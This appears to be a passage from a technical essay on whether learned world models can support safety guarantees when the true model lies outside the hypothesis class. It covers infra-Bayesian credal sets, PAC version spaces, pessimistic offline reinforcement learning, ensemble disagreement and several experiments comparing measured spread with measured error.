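An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a set of outcome distributions, called a credal set, where an ordinary hypothesis assigns a single distribution. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, count a hypothesis as true if, after every history and for every action, the actual distribution lies in the assigned set. Under this definition, the distribution can change within the set from round to round and depend on the agent's past actions, and more than one hypothesis can be true at once.

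For the machine, one such hypothesis could be that the failure rate is 1% at low load, 3% at medium load and anywhere from 0 to 100% at high load. This is a partial explanation of the kind that Bengio and colleagues proposed. It is true, although it doesn't narrow down the rate at high load, while the theory that fitted the records best, a constant rate of 2%, is false.

Realizability even becomes trivial if the class includes a hypothesis that allows every distribution for every action. That hypothesis cannot be false, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward and puts the upper probability of harm at 1. The useful assumption is therefore that some hypothesis in the class is both true and informative.

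### What an imprecise bandit learner guarantees

Kosoy's thesis proves what an agent can achieve when it knows such a class but not which hypothesis is true. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses an arm $x$. An adversary then picks any distribution from the credal set $H(x)$ of the true hypothesis $H$. The agent observes an outcome drawn from it and collects a reward $r$ that depends on the arm and the outcome in a known way. The agent's regret is

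$$T\cdot\max_x\min_{P\in H(x)}\mathbb E_P[r]\;-\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the reward that an agent who knew $H$ could guarantee against the worst permitted adversary. It can be far below what the best arm would have earned against the distributions that actually occurred. Appel and Kosoy explain that a stricter comparison is infeasible in some multi-step problems, where regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

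Kosoy's algorithm keeps a confidence set of hypotheses. It picks the hypothesis in the set with the highest guaranteed reward, plays the best arm under that hypothesis for many rounds, and averages the outcomes. It then discards the hypotheses that conflict with the average and starts again. The main theorem limits the expected regret to

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt T+D_Z^{2}\,C\right),$$

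where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ the number of independent linear conditions that each one places on the average outcome, and $C$ the range of the rewards. $R$ is the size of the largest hypothesis in a suitable norm. $S$ is small if the conditions only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If $T$ grows a hundredfold, the leading term grows tenfold, so the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth.

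In Kosoy's simplest application, an agent sets the traffic lights in a town with three roads. Two of them start in a residential area, one leading to the beach and the other to the cinema. Residents make a constant average total number of leisure trips, but they switch between beach and cinema for reasons nobody can predict, including the light settings. The hypothesis specifies the total and lets an adversary choose the split. The agent's regret still grows only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, without any model of how people choose.

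Kosoy's theorem still requires a true hypothesis in the class, and it restricts the form of the hypotheses:

- Each credal set must be defined by linear equations in the average outcome, and these equations must depend linearly on the unknown parameters.
- The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply.

Requiring sets to be defined by equations excludes the most obvious hypotheses about harm, such as a probability between 2% and 5%. If the only observable outcome is whether harm occurred, each set must be either a single probability or the whole range from 0 to 1. Narrower intervals require inequalities, and Kosoy reports that simple examples with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. Observing more detail, such as the severity of each incident, allows more informative sets.

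Low regret also does not require an accurate model. A false hypothesis can stay in the confidence set while the observed outcomes agree with it, because the agent then gets at least the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak likewise say that their learner may never identify all the constraints, but that it does not need to learn directions the adversary never uses. A verifier does need to learn those directions, because the adversary may start using them after the proof is complete.

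In a bandit problem, every round starts afresh, so an action has no lasting effect on the state. Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to episodes of several steps and prove a regret bound of $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$, where $H$ is now the episode length, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this improves on the trivial bound only when $T$ exceeds $S^3A$, which is ten million episodes for a hundred states and ten actions. They also assume finitely many states, whereas a robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous.

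### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It stores its beliefs as a finite list of weighted distributions, each with an added constant, and judges an action by the lowest value that any entry gives it. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent moves the reward expected in those histories into the constant, which keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made beforehand. With only one entry in the list, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

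One test used two arms. The first gave a reward with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had rewarded more often for a thousand rounds, because an adversary could reverse the pattern at any time. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

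The more informative test used two arms with reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent did not know which was which. The better-paying arm also carried a small chance of a reward of −1,000 in a risky world, but not in a safe one. The Bayesian agents started with a prior probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one and instead judged each arm by the worse of the two cases.

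| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These Bayesian agents always took the action with the highest expected reward. A variant that explored by sampling from its posterior did only slightly better when given the wrong prior, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

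The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret was about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the lower-paying arm adds 0.4 to regret in those worlds, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Aryal and colleagues measure regret relative to the best policy given knowledge of the true world, and by this measure the infra-Bayesian agent's regret grows in proportion to time. Kosoy's definition would be more lenient if safe and risky worlds belonged to the same hypothesis, because the better-paying arm would then guarantee only a poor payoff.

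Both kinds of agent considered safe and risky worlds, and the true world was always one or the other, so the experiment does not test what happens when the truth lies outside the class. Even the Bayesian with the wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so realizability held in its Bayesian form. The results show the value of planning for the worst case when a prior is badly wrong, in a problem with two arms and no changing state.

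### The cost of computation

Kosoy's thesis leaves open how long the learner's calculations take. For one special case, Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

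Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, which most computer scientists believe rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. This happens if the set of arms is a polytope with many faces, if the constraints contain products of three unknowns instead of two, or if the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The simplex case matters because Kosoy represents any finite list of outcomes, such as no incident, near miss and harm, as the corners of a simplex.

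In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so particular problems may be manageable. But a realistic world model needs much richer hypotheses than linear equations on a ball.

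### Credal sets in learning theory

Other researchers use credal sets to relax the assumption that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, assumes that both distributions belong to one credal set $\mathcal Q$. Let $L_p(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ makes a wrong prediction on data from $p$. Cuzzolin proposes two versions of realizability:

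$$\text{credal:}\quad L_{p}(h)=0\ \text{ for some } h\in\mathcal F \text{ and some } p\in\mathcal Q,$$

$$\text{uniform credal:}\quad\text{for every } p\in\mathcal Q \text{ there is an } h_p\in\mathcal F \text{ with } L_p(h_p)=0.$$

The classical proof relies on a perfect model making no mistakes on the training data, so the model that training selects makes none either. Cuzzolin shows that credal realizability does not ensure this, because the training data may come from a different distribution in the set than the one on which the model is perfect. Uniform credal realizability does ensure it, but the aim is to limit the worst error over all of $\mathcal Q$, and a model that is perfect on the training distribution can still be wrong on another. For example, a model may predict a machine's behavior perfectly at low and medium load and fail at high load. Cuzzolin presents the theorem as a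 sketch and leaves the full treatment to future work.

Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, infer the credal set from several training sets, each of which may come from a different distribution. They derive bounds for finite classes of models with and without realizability, and for infinite classes. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) restates one of their results for a model $\hat h$ trained on data from $P$ and used on data from $Q$. With high probability,

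$$L_Q(\hat h)-L_P(h^*)\le\epsilon^*+\operatorname{diam}(\mathcal Q),$$

where $h^*$ is the best model in the class for the training distribution and $\epsilon^*$ is the error from having limited data. The diameter is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions in the set give to any event.

This bound requires both $P$ and $Q$ to lie in the credal set, but no model has to be perfect. If all the training runs were at low or medium load and 5% of future runs will be at high load, the diameter is at least 0.05. If all future runs will be at high load, "the load is high" has probability 0 under one distribution and 1 under the other, so the diameter is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Training sets from only low and medium load also give no direct evidence that the credal set should include high load.

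### The price of a wider set

One simple way to widen a credal set is to mix a fitted distribution with an arbitrary one. If the fitted model puts the probability of harm at 2% and the arbitrary distribution has weight $\epsilon$, the upper probability is $0.02\,(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon$. Covering a true probability of 20% requires an $\epsilon$ of about 18%, and covering the machine's 30% failure rate at high load requires about 29%. The engineer would have to choose $\epsilon$ without knowing the true probability or the failure rate.

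If a model rules out harm entirely but a verifier allows a weight of $\epsilon$ on an arbitrary distribution at each step, the guarantee shrinks quickly over many steps, as it does with a per-step error probability of $\epsilon$ in the calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues. A 99.9% guarantee over a thousand steps therefore allows a weight of only about one in a million at each step. The credal set is then barely wider than the original model, and the assumption that it contains the truth is nearly as strong as it was for the single model.

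A set can be wide without weakening the bound if its distributions differ only in ways that do not affect safety. Suppose a mechanical stop prevents a robot arm from reaching further than one metre. A hypothesis that specifies only this limit leaves open the arm's speed, its path and the behaviour of everyone in the room. It still assigns zero probability to the arm hitting someone standing two metres away, as long as the stop holds and the robot's base does not move.

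## The PAC version: confidence sets with and without realizability

Someone has to choose the width of a credal set. In PAC theory, the size of the confidence set is instead calculated from the number of observations. This requires no prior, and the guarantees hold with high probability over the data.

Suppose a robot arm jams whenever its load exceeds some limit. An engineer considers 1,000 models, with limits of 0.1 kg, 0.2 kg and so on up to 100 kg, and each model predicts a jam at every load above its limit. The engineer picks loads at random between 0 and 100 kg, records without error whether the arm jams at each one, and discards every model that gets any of these results wrong. The surviving models form the version space.

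### How many examples the engineer needs

Write $L(f)$ for the probability that model $f$ is wrong about a new load from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If $L(f)>\epsilon$, the model gets $N$ independent lifts right with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N\le e^{-\epsilon N}$. The class has $|\mathcal F|$ models, so the probability that even one such bad model survives is at most $|\mathcal F|e^{-\epsilon N}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

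$$N\ \ge\ \frac1\epsilon\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

For 1,000 models, 5% error and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is $20\ln 20{,}000\approx198.1$, so 199 lifts are enough. At the same error and confidence, the bound gives 337 lifts for a million models and about 440 million for a network with a million 32-bit weights.

This calculation needs realizability only to guarantee that some model fits all the examples. Any model that does is probably accurate on average, whether or not the class contains the truth. If every model in the class is wrong about the same 2% of loads, a model can fit all 199 lifts only if none of them falls in that 2%, which has a probability of about 2%. Otherwise the version space ends up empty, and the engineer knows that the class is wrong.

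Shashua's *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2008) treats the unrealizable case of finite classes separately. Without a perfect model, a learner has to compare error rates, and estimating a rate takes more data than catching a single mistake. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,500 lifts ensure, with 95% confidence, that the model with the fewest recorded mistakes has an error rate at most 5 percentage points above that of the best model in the class. The guarantee no longer limits the error itself, because the best model can have any error rate.

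Both results concern averages over the loads that the engineer sampled. A model with an average error of 5% may be wrong about every load between 95 and 100 kg. If a planner chooses only loads in that range, all of the model's predictions are wrong even though the guarantee still holds.

### What unanimous agreement proves

The version space can also support a claim about a single load. Suppose the heaviest load the arm lifted was 59.6 kg and the lightest that jammed it was 60.5 kg. Nine models fit these results, with limits from 59.6 to 60.4 kg, and all of them predict a jam at 80 kg. If the class contains the true model, that model is among the nine, so the arm certainly jams at 80 kg.

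This argument uses no probability and does not depend on how the engineer chose the loads. It holds even at 500 kg, far outside the tested range. The width $w(x)$ is zero at these loads, so the error is zero too.

*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) studies learners that use this principle. A selective classifier predicts on some inputs and abstains on the others. In the realizable case, the consistent selective strategy predicts only where the whole version space agrees, so it never makes a mistake. Its drawback is the share of inputs on which it abstains.

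They use the disagreement coefficient to analyze how often the classifier abstains. Take all models that differ from a given model on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs, find the fraction of inputs on which they do not all agree, and divide it by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio. It is 2 for the jamming limits, because models within $r$ of the true limit disagree only in a band of width $2r$ around it. When the coefficient is small, the abstention rate falls roughly as $1/N$. After 199 lifts, the gap between the heaviest successful load and the lightest jamming load is about 1 kg on average, so the classifier abstains on about 1% of loads.

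Other classes of about the same size are much less favourable. Suppose the arm has 1,000 settings, and the engineer's models are "it never jams" and, for each setting, "it jams only at this one". The arm does not jam in 199 random tests, which cover about 180 different settings. Any two surviving models differ at no more than two settings, so each has an average error of at most 0.2%. But for every untested setting, one surviving model predicts a jam. The surviving models therefore all agree only on the 18% of settings that the engineer has already tested, and the disagreement coefficient is about 1,000.

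Five networks trained on these tests would probably all predict that the arm never jams. Their average error would be tiny and their spread zero, but the version space would still allow a jam at any of about 820 settings. A planner that searches all the settings could pick the one that jams.

### Agreement when the class is wrong

With noisy data or a misspecified class, usually no model in the class fits all the data. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv therefore aim for a weaker property, pointwise-competitiveness. A selective classifier is pointwise-competitive if every prediction it makes matches that of the best model in the class.

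An algorithm called LESS achieves this with high probability. It keeps every model whose error rate on the data is within a certain margin of the lowest one, and predicts only where all the remaining models agree. The margin is large enough that the best-in-class model is very likely to be among them. For $m$ examples and a failure probability $\delta$, it equals

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)}{m}},$$

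where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. The jamming limits have $d=1$. At 95% confidence the margin is 21 percentage points with 10,000 lifts and 2.4 with a million.

Now suppose the arm jams above 60 kg and also, because of a resonance, between 20 and 22 kg. The best-in-class model still has a limit of 60 kg and is wrong on 2% of loads. With 10,000 lifts, LESS keeps limits from roughly 39 to 81 kg. All of these models predict no jam at 21 kg, so the classifier does too. It matches the best-in-class model, as the theorem guarantees, but the arm always jams at that load. With a million lifts, the classifier abstains only between about 58 and 62 kg and still makes the same mistake at 21 kg.

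In this example, about 200 of the 10,000 recorded lifts jam between 20 and 22 kg, so a plot of the errors against load would reveal the problem. It would not if the engineer had tested no loads in that range. The agreement test does not check where the errors fall.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv improve on LESS with ILESS, whose margin depends on the error rate $R(f^*)$ of the best-in-class model. The margin shrinks roughly as $1/m$ if that rate is close to zero and as $\sqrt{R(f^*)/m}$ otherwise. When the disagreement coefficient is small, ILESS abstains on at most about a fraction $R(f^*)+1/m$ of inputs, up to logarithmic factors. It does not need to know $R(f^*)$ because it estimates it from the training error.

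They also turn ILESS into an active learner, which collects labels only where the remaining models disagree and can therefore need far fewer of them. But in the resonance example, an active learner would stop collecting labels at 21 kg once the remaining limits were all well above it. Engineers who collect new data wherever an ensemble disagrees face the same risk, because this method steers data collection away from errors that all the members share.

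Checking every remaining model for agreement at $x$ is hard, but Gelbhart and El-Yaniv note that solving a single constrained training problem is enough. The learner looks for the best-fitting model among those that give the opposite answer at $x$. If even that model falls outside the margin, all the remaining models agree at $x$. For neural networks this search is only heuristic, like the one in QUAM.

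### Choosing a policy for the worst plausible model

An agent's world model predicts distributions over next states, and small errors in these predictions add up over many steps. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) extends the confidence-set argument to this case. Its method, CPPO, learns a policy from $N$ recorded transitions without interacting with the environment.

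CPPO first finds the model $\hat P$ that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. It then keeps every model in the class that is close to $\hat P$ on the data:

$$\mathcal F_N=\Big\{P\in\mathcal F:\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x_i),P(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)^2\le\xi\Big\},\qquad \xi=\frac{c_1\ln(c_2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, $x_i$ a recorded state and action, and the $c$'s are unspecified constants. Let $V_P(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under model $P$, with rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor $\gamma$. CPPO judges each policy by its worst case and picks the best:

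$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi \hat V(\pi),\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal F_N}V_P(\pi).$$

If the true transition model $P^*$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$V_{P^*}(\pi)-V_{P^*}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{c_3}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\ln(c_2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The coefficient $C_\pi$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. It is the largest ratio, over all models in the class, of a model's average squared distance from $P^*$ at those states and actions to its average squared distance from $P^*$ on the data distribution.

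The proof needs realizability from its first step. Because $P^*$ is in the class, the best-fitting model must be close to $P^*$ on the data distribution, and therefore $P^*$ is very likely in $\mathcal F_N$. It follows that every model in $\mathcal F_N$ is close to $P^*$ on average over the data, and $C_\pi$ converts this average into one over the states that $\pi$ visits. The last step compares policies:

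$$V_{P^*}(\pi)-V_{P^*}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V_{P^*}(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)+\hat V(\hat\pi)-V_{P^*}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V_{P^*}(\pi)-\hat V(\pi).$$

The left inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat V$. The right inequality holds because $\hat V$ is a minimum over models that include $P^*$, so $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ cannot exceed the true value. If $P^*$ is not in $\mathcal F_N$, the right inequality can fail. CPPO would still return a policy and a worst-case value, with no indication that the inequality had failed.

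For a safety proof, the most useful part is $\hat V(\pi)\le V_{P^*}(\pi)$, which holds for all policies at once. If the robot earns 1 for each step without a collision and 0 otherwise, $\hat V(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the expected discounted number of collision-free steps. The bound doesn't require limiting the model's error at individual states, and it stays valid if the policy visits states missing from the records, though poor coverage can loosen it. However, a verifier would need numerical values for the constants in $\xi$.

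The theorem's bound on the lost reward is very loose. With 1,000 models, $\gamma=0.99$, 95% confidence and perfect coverage ($C_\pi=1$), guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100 would require about a billion transitions, even if all the constants were 1.

A small model class can extrapolate well if it contains the true model. For the vehicle whose recorded speeds run from 0 to 1, and a policy that always drives at speed 3, $C_\pi$ is only 27 if the class contains only straight lines $cv$, the true drag is one of them, and we measure distance by the difference in predicted drag. Two lines that differ at speed 3 also differ below speed 1, where there are data to distinguish them. Uehara and Sun derive similar refinements for several structured classes. In a factored system, for example, where each state variable depends on only a few others, the data need to cover each small group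 of variables rather than every combination of all of them.

Uehara and Sun concede that realizability is usually a stronger assumption for methods that learn a transition model than for methods that learn only the value of each action. A transition model must get the whole distribution of next states right. But the value-based methods they compare with often need another assumption, Bellman completeness, which, unlike realizability, can fail when an engineer enlarges the class. CPPO also has to find the worst model for each policy, which is practical for small finite systems. Uehara and Sun leave a formal analysis of approximate methods for larger systems to future work. Their more practical alternative samples models from a posterior, but its guarantee holds only on average over true models drawn from the prior.

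### A bound that starts from the conclusion

Yu and colleagues reach a similar guarantee for MOPO without mentioning a model class. Their theorem takes an admissible error estimator $u(s,a)$, an upper bound on the model's error, as given. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model, and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the path that the policy takes in the model. MOPO picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return $\tilde J(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. Then, for every policy $\pi$,

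$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde J(\pi)\ =\ \hat J(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first and last inequalities use the assumption on $u$, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\tilde J$. The factor of 2 appears because the model's estimate of a good policy's return may be too low by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, an error bound of 0.001 at every step gives $\epsilon_u=0.1$ and a possible loss of 19.8 out of a maximum return of 100.

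Like CPPO, MOPO uses a pessimistic value that never exceeds the true one. But CPPO derives its pessimism from realizability and the data, while MOPO assumes a bound $u$ on the model's error at every state and action, which is what an engineer would want to prove. In principle, this assumption could hold even for a misspecified model, if someone had another way to find $u$.

Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts as their heuristic. They justify it by noting that a learned variance can recover the true noise "when the model is well-specified", so this justification again assumes realizability. But a perfect model of a noisy system would still get a large penalty, and a wrong model would get a small one if it predicted little noise.

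They also compared this penalty with others, including one based on ensemble disagreement and one based on the true prediction error, which they could obtain from the simulator for two of the four tasks. In the last two tasks in the table, the simulated robot has to do something that the recorded behaviour was not meant to achieve. The numbers are average returns over six runs.

| Penalty | Running, mixed data | Walking, mixed data | Jumping while running | Running at an angle |
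|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

On the new tasks, the method succeeded only with a penalty. On the first task, both heuristics scored about the same as no penalty. In the jumping task, penalizing by the learned standard deviation scored slightly higher than penalizing by the true error, so a high return does not show that a penalty bounds the error. Yu and colleagues also let the user choose $\lambda$, and advise a larger value if the heuristic underestimates the true error. Getting a guarantee this way would require knowing the true error at every state and action.

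### When the class is wrong by a known amount

Suppose the class does not contain $P^*$, but some model $P^\circ$ in it is within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of $P^*$ at every state and action. The inequality that Uehara and Sun use to compare policy values then implies that no policy's value differs between the two models by more than $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. If $P^\circ$ is in the confidence set, the worst-case value satisfies

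$$\hat V(\pi)\ \le\ V_{P^*}(\pi)+\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The guarantee therefore weakens in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the multiplier is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. Keeping the correction to at most 1 on a scale of 100 requires $\epsilon\le0.0001$.

The confidence set must also contain $P^\circ$. In a regression with unlimited data, the fitted model is at most as far from the truth as $P^\circ$ is, measured by root-mean-square error on the data, so the two can be up to $2\epsilon$ apart, where $\epsilon$ now bounds the error of the predictions. The radius must not shrink below that distance, however many observations arrive. If it goes to zero, as $\xi$ does, the set will eventually exclude $P^\circ$ unless the fit converges to it.

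For models that are linear in their coefficients, a radius of $\epsilon$ is enough, because the fit is the projection of the truth onto the class. In the drag example, this radius gives an allowance of about 9.5 at speed 3, the same as Bogunovic and Krause's formula.

### When nobody knows the amount

An engineer can often estimate how wrong the model class is on the data distribution. ILESS does this using the training error. In the drag example, the noise variance is known to be 0.01, but the average squared residual of the fitted line is about 0.0225. The excess of 0.0125 is the model's average squared error on the data.

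To turn this into a limit on the error at speed 3, the engineer needs the coefficient $C_\pi$. If the true law were a straight line, the coefficient would be 27, and the error at speed 3 could be at most $\sqrt{27\times0.0125}\approx0.58$. But the true law is $v^2$, so the coefficient for the same class of lines is 3,672 and the limit is 6.8, just above the actual error of 6.75. The average error on the data is the same in both calculations, but the coefficients differ because the relation between a model's errors at low speeds and its error at speed 3 depends on the true law.

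An engineer could also prepare several classes, from simple to complex, and use the data to choose one that is large enough. In ordinary supervised learning, not knowing the right class in advance adds only a logarithmic overhead. Zhu (2023) proves in *Interactive Machine Learning* that the overhead is polynomial for a learner that tries to minimize regret and sees only the results of its own actions. The engineer can also reject a class only where it fails to fit the data.

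### Diversity in a PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory provides PAC guarantees for weighted averages of models, which is what an ensemble's pooled prediction is. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, uses it to explain why disagreement between members can be useful when no model is true. Let $Q$ be the weights on models $\tau$, and $\bar P=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)P_\tau$ the pooled prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithmic loss of the pooled prediction is at most the average loss of the members. Masegosa sharpens this to

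$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\bar P(Z)\big]\ \le\ \sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,\mathbb E\big[-\log P_\tau(Z)\big]-\mathbb V(Q),$$

$$\mathbb V(Q)=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\big(P_\tau(Z)-\bar P(Z)\big)^2}{2\max_\tau P_\tau(Z)^2}\right].$$

The variance term $\mathbb V(Q)$ measures how much the members disagree about observed outcomes. In the fair-coin example, two equally weighted members give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their average loss is 1.20. The variance term is 0.10, so the pooled loss is at most 1.10. The actual pooled loss is 0.69, the lowest any prediction can achieve for a fair coin. A tighter version of the inequality lowers the bound to 0.99.

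As in the ambiguity decomposition, disagreement has a minus sign here, so this bound does not support reading a large spread as a warning.

With high probability over the data, the right-hand side of the first inequality is in turn at most its average over the $N$ recorded observations plus

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\tfrac12\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac12\psi}{cN},$$

where $P$ is the prior and $c$ a positive constant. The term $\psi$ depends on the unknown true distribution, so nobody can calculate the bound without further assumptions. It does not depend on the weights, however, so a learner can still look for the weights that minimize the bound. The older bound without $\mathbb V(Q)$ is lowest, for $c=1$, at the ordinary Bayesian posterior. When it is applied to ensembles, its minimum can be a set of identical models.

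Masegosa tested the new bound by training small networks on two image datasets. Each ensemble's members started from the same weights and saw the same batches of data, so only the variance term could make them differ. The ensembles predicted test data better than a single network did. A related method that fits a bell curve over the weights also improved on its standard version, except in classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, where no method of that kind beat a single network.

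These results concern expected loss over data from the same source as the training set. As with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a rare state barely affects that average even if the prediction there is badly wrong, and a state that never occurs in the data adds nothing. The variance term is an average over the same data, so it gives no information about whether the members would disagree at a state absent from the training data.

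## Measured spread and measured error in dynamics models

An ensemble whose members agree closely can still be wrong for three reasons. The confidence set may not contain the true dynamics, the members may sample that set poorly, or the code may omit part of the disagreement when it computes the spread. All three produce an error much larger than the spread. Researchers can tell them apart most easily in simulations where they choose the true dynamics.

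### A blood-clotting model with a known truth

Varner (2026), in *ParetoEnsembles.jl*, simulated blood clotting with a model made up of differential equations for 34 chemical species, with 42 rate constants. The model predicts how the concentration of thrombin, an enzyme that drives clotting, changes over time. Varner simulated thrombin curves at three doses of the protein that triggers clotting and added 15% noise. Varner then used a random search to find values of ten rate constants that reproduced the noisy curves, keeping the other 32 fixed. The search kept 222 sets of values that fitted about equally well, and these formed the ensemble. Varner compared the ensemble's predictions with the true curves at three other doses.

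In the first version, the fixed constants had their true values, so the hypothesis class contained the truth. Over five repetitions with fresh noise, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered the true curve at 87% to 90% of time points on average. The intervals for the time when thrombin starts to rise always contained the true value, but those for the peak concentration contained the true peak in only 40% of the repetitions.

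Since realizability held, the poor coverage of the peak points to a sampling problem. Varner suggests that the search mostly explored changes that affect the fit and neglected combinations of constants that fit almost equally well but predict different peaks. The ensemble's 95% intervals are also quantiles of whatever the search kept, not of a posterior sample, so they don't guarantee coverage.

In the second version, Varner changed six of the fixed constants by 30% before generating the data but left them at their old values in the fitted model. No values of the ten adjustable constants could then reproduce the true curve exactly. The 95% intervals now covered the true curve at only 31% to 48% of time points.

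The predicted peaks were within 4% to 6% of the truth, about as accurate as in the first version. The timing was worse, because the ensemble predicted the start of the rise 5% to 9% too late. On a steep curve, even a short delay can put many time points outside a narrow band, which probably explains part of the drop in coverage.

Both versions used the same search method and the same kind of data, so the misspecification is the most likely cause of the drop. But Varner describes repeated runs only for the correct model. The figures for the misspecified model come from three curves, and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Misspecification could also have made the search less thorough.

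Intervals from a misspecified model can still cover held-out measurements. Varner also fitted the model to published laboratory measurements, which it does not describe exactly. The intervals contained the measurements at two held-out concentrations of prothrombin, the precursor of thrombin. Both concentrations lay between ones used for fitting, so this tested interpolation.

### Forces between atoms

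Simulations of materials calculate the forces between atoms from an interatomic potential, a formula for energy like the ones Swinburne and Perez fitted. The quantum-mechanical calculations used to fit the potential give the same answer every time. *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) concludes that the potential's error is therefore approximation error, and that a Bayesian posterior is far too narrow.

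The potentials in that paper are linear in their coefficients, so least squares has an exact solution and training can't miss the best fit. The posterior has an exact formula, so its narrowness can't come from drawing too few members. With noise also ruled out, the remaining explanation is that no model in the class fits.

According to Perez (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, misspecification is now the main source of uncertainty in many potentials, ahead of a lack of training data. For tungsten, Perez used a method that accounts for misspecification, and the resulting uncertainties enclosed the errors in a broad range of material properties outside the training data, including defect properties.

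In the drag example, a similar approach covered the measured speeds but failed at speed 3. The tungsten result suggests that the potential's errors in those properties resembled its errors on the training data. Perez measured error against further quantum-mechanical calculations, so the result does not account for any difference between those calculations and real tungsten.

### A robot's world model

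Researchers can't choose the true dynamics of a physical robot, but they can compare a learned model's predictions with recordings of what the robot did next. Singh tested the Robotic World Model, a neural network that Li, Krause and Hutter built to simulate a four-legged robot, and its follow-up, RWM-U. RWM-U adds an ensemble of five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward during policy training. The released data contain ten 20-second recordings at 50 steps per second, which yield 20 non-overlapping test trajectories.

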